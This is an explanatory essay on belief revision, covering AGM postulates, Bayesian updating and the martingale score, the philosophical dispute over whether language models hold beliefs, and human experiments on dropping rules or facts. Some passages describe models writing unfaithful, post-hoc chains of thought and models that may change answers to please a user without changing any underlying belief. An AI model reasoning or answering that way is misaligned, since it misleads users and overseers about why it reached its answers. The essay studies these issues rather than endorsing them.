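# Human-like belief revision in large language models, and what chain-of-thought reasoning shows about it

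## Belief revision, chains of thought, and the question asked of language models

Belief revision means changing what someone believes to take in new information, which may conflict with their existing beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists have treated it as a subject of its own since the mid-1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew out of older work by programmers, who needed procedures for updating databases, and by philosophers, who wanted to know how scientists and other reasoners ought to change their theories and probability judgements. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) distinguish normative theories, which specify how a rational agent should revise its beliefs, from descriptive theories, which model how people and machines do it.

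Researchers also study belief revision in large language models. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Users contradict these models, correct them and give them documents that conflict with their training data, and the models sometimes change their answers in response. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning reads like a record of someone changing their mind. Whether models revise their beliefs as people do and whether the written reasoning accurately records the change are separate questions that need separate evidence.

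### One contradiction and four ways out

Suppose someone believes that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that Anna is worried. It follows that Anna finds it hard to concentrate. Then a friend reports that Anna is concentrating well. This example adapts a problem that Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave to participants in a series of user studies, reported in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*

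The believer can drop the rule. That removes the contradiction, but it also removes every other prediction the rule supported. If Ben is worried too, for example, the believer no longer has any reason to expect him to struggle.

A gentler option is to add an exception to the rule, so that worried people find it hard to concentrate unless they have good ways of coping. Psychologists call a condition under which a rule fails a disabling condition, and Vasileiou and colleagues supplied coping strategies as the disabling condition for this item. The amended rule still applies to Ben if he has no such strategies. Together with the other two statements, it also implies something new, that Anna has good ways of coping, and the believer could check this.

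A third possibility is to drop the fact and decide that Anna was never worried. The rule then still holds for everybody, but any other conclusion that depended on her being worried loses its support. For example, one version of the item adds the rule that worried people have insomnia, so a believer who decides that Anna is not worried loses that reason to think she has insomnia.

Finally, the believer can reject the news and conclude that the friend misjudged. Vasileiou and colleagues ruled this out by telling participants that they knew the new information to be true. The option remains in ordinary life and in conversations between a user and a language model, where the user may be wrong.

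Logic shows that the statements cannot all be true, but it does not determine which one to give up. The two main standards of good revision differ on how to choose.

### The AGM postulates and minimal change

The AGM standard is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows logically from it. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. Under an equation named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, revising K by a sentence p means first contracting by the negation of p and then expanding by p, or K\*p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The believer in the Anna example therefore first stops believing that Anna finds it hard to concentrate and then adds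 the news. The contraction must also remove the rule or "Anna is worried", because together they imply that she finds it hard to concentrate.

Six basic postulates constrain revision. One of them, closure, requires the revised set of beliefs, like the original, to contain all its own logical consequences. The other five are easier to see in the example.

Success requires the revised set to contain the new sentence. The believer must end up holding that Anna is concentrating well, so rejecting the friend's report violates the postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Success as the most controversial of the six, since a reasonable agent may find some claims so implausible that nothing would make them believable. Logicians have defined revision operations that don't require it. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any new information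 that conflicts with it. In selective revision, the agent may accept only part of the new information. An experimenter who scores a language model against Success counts every refusal of new information as an error, including when the model keeps a correct answer although a user insists on a false one, which we would not ordinarily call a mistake.

Consistency requires the revised set of beliefs to be free of contradiction, as long as the new information does not contradict itself. A believer who accepts the report about Anna but still asserts both the rule and that Anna is worried violates this requirement. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the believer's set would imply every sentence.

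Under Inclusion, the revised set may contain only what follows from the old beliefs together with the news. Vacuity applies when the news contradicts none of the old beliefs, and requires the believer to keep them all and accept whatever follows from them and the news. Neither constrains the believer in this case. The news about Anna contradicts the old beliefs, so Vacuity does not apply, and since everything follows from a contradiction, Inclusion excludes nothing. Both would constrain a believer who accepts the rule but has no opinion about whether Anna is worried, and who then hears that she is concentrating well. Vacuity requires this believer to keep the rule and conclude that Anna is not worried. Throwing out the rule would violate Vacuity, because the news does not contradict this believer's old beliefs. Inclusion stops the believer from concluding anything further, for example that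 Anna has taken up meditation.

Extensionality requires logically equivalent pieces of new information to lead to the same revised beliefs. Someone who drops the rule on hearing "Anna is concentrating well" but drops the fact on hearing "it is false that Anna is not concentrating well" violates this requirement. There is reason to test this in language models, since *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changing only the arrangement of examples in a prompt changed models' answers.

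These postulates are norms, and real believers will break them. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) points out that a real case that breaks a postulate counts as an irrational revision and does not refute the theory. No finite reasoner could satisfy the theory exactly, because it requires a set of beliefs that contains all its own consequences, and such a set is infinite. Almeida and Casals also note that AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

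The postulates rest on the principle of minimal change, which is that a reviser should give up no more than is needed to restore consistency. AGM makes this principle precise for contraction with a further postulate, Recovery, under which someone who removes a belief and later adds it back regains everything they believed at the start. Recovery has well-known counterexamples. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. When a reliable source later says that she did have a child, Recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, even though the reader's only source for them is the novel.

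In Anna's case, minimal change alone does not decide whether to give up the rule or the fact. Suppose the believer's basic commitments form a list of just these two items. The largest parts of the list that no longer imply the unwanted conclusion are the rule alone and the fact alone. Each keeps one item and loses one, so counting items does not favor either. A cautious reviser who keeps only what the two parts have in common keeps nothing. AGM breaks such ties with a selection function, which picks the parts most worth keeping, and the postulates leave the choice of that function largely to the believer.

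Gärdenfors proposed choosing which belief to give up by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry. Laws of nature explain more than single facts do, so the reviser should generally keep the law. By that reasoning, the believer should conclude that Anna is not worried. Vasileiou and colleagues similarly call dropping a fact "minimal" and dropping or altering a rule "non-minimal". They state that this differs from the classical notion of minimal change, on which either choice is equally acceptable. People often depart from minimal change, however it is defined.

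Whether a revision counts as minimal also depends on how the beliefs are represented. A rule with an exception is weaker than the rule without one, so a logically closed set of beliefs that contains the original rule already contains the amended one, and the believer can drop the first and keep the second. If the beliefs are instead a short list of basic commitments, which logicians call a belief base, the amended rule was only a consequence of the original. It is lost when the original is dropped, and the believer has to add it to the list. The same sensible response to Anna therefore counts as keeping a belief under one representation and adding one under the other. A report that a person or a model "violated minimal change" means little unless the experimenter says what they counted.

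### Bayesian updating and predictable drift

Basic AGM treats belief as all or nothing. Someone who is fairly sure that Anna is worried has the same belief set as someone who is certain of it, and only the entrenchment ordering captures the difference. Bayesian updating instead gives each claim a probability and changes it in proportion to how much better the claim predicts the evidence than its rivals do.

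Take the claim that Anna has good ways of coping, and let the believer start by giving it a probability of 0.30. The evidence is that she reads through a long contract in one sitting. The believer thinks this has a probability of 0.8 if she copes well and 0.2 if she does not. There are then two routes to the evidence:

- Anna copes well and finishes the contract: 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- Anna does not cope well and finishes it anyway: 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14.

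The evidence therefore has a total probability of 0.38. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the claim, called the posterior, is the claim's share of that total, which is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 3 to 7, and the evidence is four times as likely under the claim as under its rival, so the posterior odds are 12 to 7.

So the rule determines the size of a change as well as its direction. A believer who moved from 0.30 to 0.95 on this evidence would be over-updating, which means changing a belief more than the evidence justifies. One who moved only to 0.35 would be updating too little. The AGM postulates don't rule out either error, because a believer can make either one without contradicting themselves.

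Suppose instead that Anna puts the contract down after a page. The probability of that was 0.62, of which the claim accounts for 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the posterior falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. Before looking, the believer has a 0.38 chance of ending at 0.63 and a 0.62 chance of ending at 0.10. The weighted average is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, the same as the prior. This holds whatever the numbers are. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of reaching it gives the probability that the claim is true and the evidence appears, and the probability that the claim is true and the evidence does not appear, which together add up to the prior.

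In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky illustrates what goes wrong without this rule using the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The courts treated an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, since witches were thought to feign virtue. They counted both fear and calm in prison against her. If both possible outcomes would raise confidence in a belief, that confidence should already have been higher.

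For a rational Bayesian reasoner, the expected change in belief at the next update is therefore zero. Statisticians call this the martingale property. The reasoner may still know which direction is more likely. In the Anna case, the probability is more likely to fall than to rise, 0.62 against 0.38, but the fall would be about 0.20 and the rise about 0.33, so the two balance on average.

He and colleagues turned the property into a measurement for language models. They take the position expressed at the very beginning of a model's output as the prior belief and the position at the end of its reasoning as the posterior. A second model acts as judge and gives each a score between 0 and 1. They then run a regression across many questions:

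Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here Δb is the change in the score, b_prior the starting score, β₀ a constant and ε the error. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive slope means high starting scores tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so reasoning pushes the model further in the direction it already leaned. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment and report finding it widely across models and prompts, on forecasting questions, contested value questions and judgements about academic papers.

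A positive slope is weaker evidence of irrational updating than it looks, because the theorem averages over the reasoner's own expectations about the evidence, whereas a regression averages over what happened. Suppose a believer gives a probability of 0.30 to many claims like the one about Anna, and 60 per cent of them are true. The evidence will then turn up 56 per cent of the time, and the believer's average posterior will be about 0.40. This upward drift is predictable, even though the believer applied Bayes' rule perfectly to a bad prior. Similarly, a model whose first answers are too close to 0.5 would show a positive slope if its reasoning merely corrected them. He and colleagues do report that higher scores go with lower accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known, which is evidence against that explanation in their case. The slope can also miss a real violation, since a model that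 always moved up by 0.1 would have a slope of zero. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) instead examines whether a model's successive predictions satisfy the property relative to text that the same model generated. This checks the model against its own expectations, and so separates incoherent updating from a poor starting point.

### The texts that models write

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the answer depends on how developers trained the model. Most experiments only require stated beliefs. A stated belief is a claim that the model's output presents as true, or the probability the output gives to a claim, whether or not the model has a corresponding inner state. Experimenters compare stated beliefs before and after they supply the news about Anna.

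A chain of thought is reasoning in words that a model writes before its final answer. It comes in different forms, which are easy to confuse. In the original form, the user asks the model to think step by step, or shows it a few problems with worked solutions, and the model writes its own steps. Without such a prompt, the same model may give only an answer, so researchers can directly compare its answers with and without the prompt.

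A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The recorded text of one chain of thought is called a reasoning trace. He and colleagues also distinguish the earlier prompting technique from what they call reinforced reasoning. Because one comes from prompting and the other from training, results about one may not hold for the other. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours whatever text leads to rewarded answers, whether or not that text is accurate.

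A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence the answer. If a model answers "drop the rule" and the user then asks why, the explanation may happen to be accurate, but it played no part in the choice because it was written afterwards.

However, a chain of thought may not influence the answer even though it comes first. Something in the prompt may have settled the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, in which case the chain of thought is post-hoc reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what in fact determined the answer. Suppose a prompt about Anna offers two options, (a) give up the rule and (b) give up the fact. The model writes a thoughtful paragraph about coping strategies and picks (a). An experimenter then swaps the options, and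 the model writes an equally thoughtful paragraph about how easily one misreads a friend's mood and picks (a) again, which now means giving up the fact. The order of the options evidently determined both answers, but neither paragraph mentions it, so both are unfaithful even though their arguments are reasonable. Since the quality of an argument doesn't indicate whether it is faithful, reading traces closely is a poor way to check their faithfulness.

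### Revising well, revising as people do, and reporting the revision

Belief revision in language models raises three questions: whether a model revises its beliefs well, whether it revises them as people do, and whether its text accurately describes how it revised them. A model can succeed at any one of these and fail at the other two.

A model might respond to every problem like Anna's by giving up the fact, on the principle that general rules matter more than single observations. It could satisfy every AGM postulate and would follow Gärdenfors's advice, but it would differ from human participants, who mostly find fault with the rule. Another model might closely reproduce the human pattern, including the cases in which people discard more than they need to. It would imitate people well but revise its beliefs poorly by the standard of minimal change. A third might write "both options look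 equally good, so I will take the one listed first" and then do so, accurately describing a bad method. A fourth might add the exception about coping to the rule, as a thoughtful person would, and explain the change fluently, but have drawn the answer from a near-identical problem in its training text. This last case is plausible because psychologists have been publishing problems of this type since the 1990s.

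Each question therefore needs different evidence. To judge whether a model revises well, an experimenter needs a standard chosen in advance, and AGM and Bayes can disagree with each other and with common sense on matters such as when to reject new information. To judge whether it revises as people do, the experimenter needs people's answers to the same problems, including their spread as well as their average. If most people amend the rule and some drop the fact, a model that amends the rule every time matches the typical participant but not the spread of answers in the group. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the model's stated reasoning is faithful. As Camargo notes, traditional AGM theory leaves out the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, so a reviser could meet every postulate and still be wrong about why it changed its mind. To test faithfulness, researchers have to alter the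 question or the trace and see whether the answer changes, or take measurements inside the model.

Role-play framing, in which the prompt tells the model to answer as a given person would, complicates all three. For example, a prompt might say, "You are Maria, a nurse of 54 who has worked nights for twenty years. You have just heard that Anna is concentrating well. What do you now think?" The target is now Maria's answer, mistakes included, so a flawless revision may be wrong if Maria would not have made it. Her chain of thought might also mention a colleague on the ward who was always calmest in a crisis. No such colleague ever influenced the model, so the sentence cannot literally report where the answer came from, although writing it may well help to produce the answer that follows.

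## Philosophical arguments over whether a model has beliefs to revise

A language model might write that Anna is worried, then read a friend's report that she is concentrating well and write that she was never worried. An experimenter can record this as a change in stated belief, but philosophers disagree about whether the model has also changed its mind in the sense that a person does. Most of the dispute is about whether folk psychology extends to a program that predicts text. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions.

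### Representations inside the model

The case that language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense starts with their internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They are confident about representation. They take five conditions for it from existing philosophical theories: the states carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and were shaped by a selective process such as evolution. They argue that language models meet all five, with training as the selective process.

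Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. That alone proves little, because the probe might have reconstructed the board from a record of the moves. So the researchers edited the activations that seemed to encode a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

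Othello-GPT is also evidence against the objection that models merely memorise. When the researchers left a quarter of the possible openings out of the training data, the model did equally well on them. Other sceptics say that a system trained only on text has no connection to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain still runs from cats, through what people write about cats, to the model. They also respond to the objection that training on next-word prediction wouldn't lead a model to represent anything, arguing that some grasp of physics is a good way to predict the next word in a physics textbook.

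These are good answers to someone who denies that models represent anything, but they don't establish belief. Goldstein and Levinstein leave that question open because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. They think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see one set of beliefs and goals behind the outputs. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe.

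Either reply limits what an experiment on revision can show. If each conversation is a separate agent, different answers in two conversations don't show that an agent changed its mind, so the experiment has to present new information in the same conversation where the model stated its original belief. If the model says what pleases the user, a user who contradicts it may change its answer without changing any underlying belief.

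One objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton, who argued in 2018 that a state that cannot change in response to strong contrary evidence is not a belief. Her reasoning is that believers ought to revise their beliefs when they meet such evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Developers fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, when training ends, which might suggest that a model in use has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from the text of the prompt, and they cite work in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as a Bayesian reasoner would. They distinguish representations stored in the weights from those that arise in the activations as the model processes a prompt, and only the second kind changes during a conversation. So a model that accepts the news about Anna has changed its mind for the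 length of the conversation, even if it has no trace of the news the next day.

### Beliefs that belong to a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies everyday words such as "believes" to the character a model plays. A developer places a text before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant, often with sample dialogue, and the model continues that text in the way its training data makes likely. The result reads like what such an assistant would say, so we can say that the assistant, as a character, believes that Paris is the capital of France. In the paper's view, the system that produces the character has no beliefs, "not even simulated versions".

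They argue that the comparison with an actor who has studied a part is slightly wrong, because the model maintains a range of characters consistent with the text so far rather than settling on one. Each new line narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user has the model regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one.

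The role-play account also applies to mistakes. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may say that France are the champions, which looks like an honest false belief. On this account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person who speaks from the standpoint of 2018. If a user then corrects it and it answers "Argentina", the character has learned something, but the model has only continued a text that now includes the correction.

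This account is best read as a claim about a particular design, and it is unclear how far it applies to current systems. Shanahan and colleagues write about the base model, before any reinforcement learning, whereas the models in most experiments have had much further training. They also note that the twenty-questions problem is easy to fix, since an agent could write its chosen object in a monologue that the user does not see. Reasoning models do write text of this kind, so one could write "Anna is worried" early in its trace and keep to it. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that once a model's role-play affects the world, the line between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". In the summary of his work on Imperial College London's page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan allows that additions to these systems could gradually make it legitimate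 to ascribe beliefs to them more literally.

### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model improvises everything, there is no reason to expect its answers on the same matter to fit together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether models' answers do. It starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Wilder adds in a blog post that predictability is not sufficient. A program that answered "drop the rule" to every question would be perfectly predictable but have no beliefs. The prediction has to rely on something that behaves as a belief should, and he thinks this requires some standard of rationality.

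They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale, or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these specified when to say yes. One prompt gave the instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. Another described missing a case as twice as bad as a needless screening. Another offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. These three prompts call for the same decision from someone who maximises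 expected points, because if p is the probability of disease, the bet gains points on average when 2p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. Given z, the answers are independent of each other, and the chance of a yes to decision j is

logit Pr(yesⱼ | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

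where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). Together α and β fix how strong the belief must be before yes becomes more likely than no, and β fixes how sharply the answer switches there. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. The probability that the model reports is assumed to scatter around z itself. This strictness matters, since with sufficiently flexible functions one number could encode any behaviour at all.

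They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also held up on a framing or domain left out of the fitting.

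In the best models, the answer to "how probable is this?" alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the answers combined, which supports the common practice of measuring revision by asking a model for a probability before and after it sees evidence. In weaker models, the stated probabilities were less predictive, and the models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder also had two models write several different passages of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers to a case was associated with differences between the passages. The degree of belief therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the particular run, which fits the suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent.

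Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of these figures and still deny that the model has beliefs. The objection has some force because the prompts told the model to reason before answering. A competent estimator that worked out the patient's risk afresh each time would also give 16 coherent answers, without any lasting state behind them. An interpretationist would not see this as a problem, since on that view having a belief consists in this kind of coherence. But the main test uses one-off decisions, so it shows that a model's answers are coherent at a given time. It does not show whether they would stay coherent after the model received contrary evidence.

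### Everyday practice as a starting point

People already talk about chatbots as if they had beliefs, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think this carries some weight. We would credit a lifelong pen-pal with a mind without ever seeing them. If a machine corresponded equally well, it would be arbitrary to refuse it the same treatment just because it is a machine. So they propose ascribing mental states by default and withdrawing the ascription if something defeats it. They limit this to states that we can understand in metaphysically undemanding terms, such as belief, desire and knowledge, and urge more caution about conscious experience.

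One possible defeater is a lack of robustness. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we start to doubt that the student can do arithmetic. Critics have the same doubt about models that fail when someone slightly rewords a task. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such failures may have another explanation. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" receives the word in chunks, without direct access to its letters, so its mistake is closer to a problem of perception. People also make systematic mistakes. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though the Ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. By the same argument, a model that breaks the Extensionality postulate when someone rewords the news about Anna may still have beliefs.

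The harder objection is that a model trained to continue human writing would sound like a believer whether or not it believed anything, so cues that are good evidence of belief in a pen-pal are weaker evidence in a model. Grzankowski and colleagues find that arguments from causal history are not decisive either, and that seems right, because a system might learn to sound like a believer by becoming one. Still, the default of attributing beliefs is weakest when a model sounds most human. For example, the training text contains many apologies followed by "I see now that I was wrong".

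### Whether the norms of revision apply

None of this settles whether a model *ought* to revise well. Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if norms of rationality don't apply to it, as with a toaster. They argue that some language models are arational and others are not.

They grant that models have internal representations but argue that a representation is a belief only if being false makes it defective. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining the same thing is not defective for that reason. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text work properly when they help it predict text. If a false but simpler picture of the world improved its predictions, the model would still be working as it should. Truth is therefore not the standard for any of its states, so none of them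 is a belief. This is also a reply to Goldstein and Levinstein, since a model could meet all five conditions on representation and still have no beliefs.

Further training can change the standard when people rate the model's answers and reward truthful ones. Training then selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera connected in the right way could have the same effect, as could training text that developers selected because it was true, but not text that merely happened to be true.

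The norm of consistency then follows. A model that only has to match its training text has no reason to be consistent, because the text is full of contradictions. A model that aims at truth does have a reason, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. To extend this to degrees of belief, they define a model's credence in a claim p from the probabilities it gives to its possible replies when someone asks whether p is the case:

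cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent, and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that dissent. If a model is asked about Anna's worry and gives a probability of 0.45 to versions of "yes", 0.15 to versions of "no" and the remaining 0.40 to evasions, its credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

The philosopher James Joyce showed why such credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that Anna is worried and also 0.6 that she is not. Whichever is true, the squared distances from the truth add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 in either case, so they are closer to the truth whether or not Anna is worried. Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every case.

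The norms discussed so far apply to a set of beliefs at one time. Hofweber and colleagues argue that Bayesian updating, a norm for how beliefs change over time, does not yet apply to language models, even those trained for truthfulness. Updating is a response to evidence, and they see no clear sense in which a language model has evidence, since it does not perceive anything. Developers can retrain a model or edit its weights, but that change comes from outside the model, and rationality requires only that the resulting beliefs be coherent.

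This is the weakest step in the argument. Hofweber and colleagues themselves say that people get evidence from communication as well as perception, and a user who tells a model that Anna is concentrating well appears to be communicating with it. If learning from the prompt counts as learning, as Goldstein and Levinstein hold, the norm can apply to it. The step about training is also weaker than it looks. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, and a model trained on their ratings may end up aiming to agree with the raters.

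### Moore's paradox and what an assertion expresses

Defining a model's credence by its assent assumes that a yes expresses what the model believes. In people, assertion and belief are connected, as the philosopher G. E. Moore showed with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because people who assert that it is raining present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models respond to this connection.

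They attributed such sentences to a speaker called Robin and asked the models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and then commented on it. This raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they did not, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence. So most of the models treated asserting a sentence, but not reading it aloud, as a commitment to believing it.

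The next experiment makes this look less like an understanding of speakers. When asked what Robin would say in various situations, most models had her assert only what she believed. If her evidence showed that a walkway was safe but she did not believe it, they had her say that it was not safe. But when asked which situations could lead to a Moorean sentence, many of the same models chose this one, although they had just ruled it out. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. In two of the four model families, Moore's name appeared in more than 89 per cent of the reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox rather than reason from the speaker's state of mind.

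Robin is also someone other than the model, and a model can correctly judge that her assertions express beliefs without having any beliefs itself. When it writes "I no longer believe that Anna is worried", it uses the sentence as a believer would, but the experiment gives no evidence either way about whether it has revised a belief.

### What would count as a revision

The model in the earlier example wrote that Anna was worried and then, after the friend's report, that she was not. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the second statement would be a revision of belief if an internal representation of Anna had changed and now guided the model's later behavior. To test this, an experimenter would have to look at the activations, or at least ask in the same conversation about things that depend on Anna's worry, such as whether she has insomnia.

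On Shanahan's account, the character has revised its belief, and the natural test is whether a person of that description would have done the same. However, the model may have changed characters. If an apologetic assistant replaces a confident expert after three contradictions, the text shows a reversal even though neither character was persuaded. A change of tone on unrelated topics would suggest such a switch.

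Smolin and Wilder's method would count a shift in z as belief revision. After the report, the model's stated probability that Anna is worried should fall, and so should its willingness to bet or act on it. If the probability falls but the bets don't change, only one answer has changed. Grzankowski and colleagues would accept ordinary signs of a changed mind, including the model's own statement that it has changed its mind, unless other evidence undermines them. For example, the model might return to its old answer as soon as the user rephrases the question.

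Hofweber and colleagues would say that whether a model has beliefs to revise depends on how developers trained it. A model trained only to predict text has none. If developers trained it to be truthful, its beliefs should be consistent after a change, whatever caused the change. But when that same model answers as Maria the nurse, truth is no longer the standard, so by Hofweber and colleagues' own test the answer is more like imagining than believing.

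## Experiments on how people revise beliefs

Psychologists who study how people revise their beliefs have mostly used short sets of sentences like the ones about Anna. They give participants a rule and a fact, contradict the conclusion that follows, and record whether participants give up the rule or the fact.

### The rule or the fact

The problems come in two logical forms. Anna's problem is an example of modus ponens: if p then q, and p, so q. The other form is modus tollens: if p then q, and not q, so not p. In a modus tollens version of Anna's problem, someone who knows the rule about worry and sees Anna concentrating would conclude that she is not worried, but would then learn that she is.

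Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave both forms to 120 students at the University of Alberta. Half the students saw letters and nonsense syllables, and half saw a story about exploring alien ruins. Each student chose among three revisions: drop the fact, drop the rule, or drop the rule and become unsure about the fact. Students dropped the fact in only 22 per cent of their choices. The preference for dropping the rule was stronger with the story than with the symbols.

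Two of the three options dropped the rule, so a student who guessed would have dropped it two thirds of the time. Students dropped it about that often on the modus tollens problems with symbols. A second experiment gave 43 students five options and used only symbols. On modus ponens problems, 35 per cent dropped just the rule and 23 per cent just the fact. On modus tollens problems, 12 per cent dropped just the rule, 26 per cent dropped just the fact, and 44 per cent became unsure about both. With meaningless symbols, then, there is little sign of a general preference between dropping the rule and dropping the fact.

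The third experiment is a better test because it used everyday language and offered one option that dropped the rule and one that dropped a fact. In one problem, a photography club admits non-students if it receives student fees and charges dues. It does both, but its by-laws turn out to exclude non-students. On problems of this type, the 35 students who took part dropped the rule in 82 per cent of their choices, contrary to Gärdenfors's advice to keep the law and give up the single fact.

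Another problem in the same experiment had two rules in a chain. Suppose that worry makes Anna lose concentration and that losing concentration makes her miss deadlines. The believer then learns that she is concentrating and has to decide what to think about the deadlines. On such problems, people marked the last link as uncertain in 81 per cent of choices, although keeping it would have been consistent. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may attend more to how beliefs depend on one another than to how many changes they make. Two further experiments compared people's choices with four formal definitions of minimal change, and people followed none of them.

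People also revise beliefs that new information doesn't contradict. In earlier work that Elio and Pelletier describe, participants first accepted that p holds if and only if q does, and later learned p. About 72 per cent concluded q, compared with 98 per cent in an ordinary deduction task. When a science-fiction story expressed the same relation less directly, 56 per cent did not conclude q, and they came to doubt the original statement. Doubting it violates the AGM postulate of Vacuity, because p contradicted nothing they had accepted.

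### Withdrawing an inference

A person can also withdraw a conclusion because they think of a way the rule could fail. Byrne (1989) introduced the standard demonstration, the suppression task, in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*. Participants read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she does have one. Virtually all accepted that she would study late. When Byrne added a second conditional, that the student will study late in the library if it stays open, only 38 per cent accepted the conclusion.

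In *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, Cariani and Rips put the typical figure across later experiments at about half. They also show that the effect depends on what the extra sentence says. People told that Alicia got wet if it was raining lose confidence in that rule when they also read that she got wet if she forgot her umbrella, but not when they read that she got wet if she fell into a pond. The umbrella suggests a way to stay dry in the rain, while the pond is just another way to get wet.

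Participants who change their minds are wrong by the standards of classical logic, because adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid. The effect remained when Cariani and Rips told participants to accept a conclusion only if it had to be true whenever the premises were, which suggests that participants were not just judging how likely the conclusion was. Cariani and Rips argue that a conditional covers only the situations that the context makes relevant. Mentioning the umbrella brings in situations that people had left out, and the rule fails in some of them.

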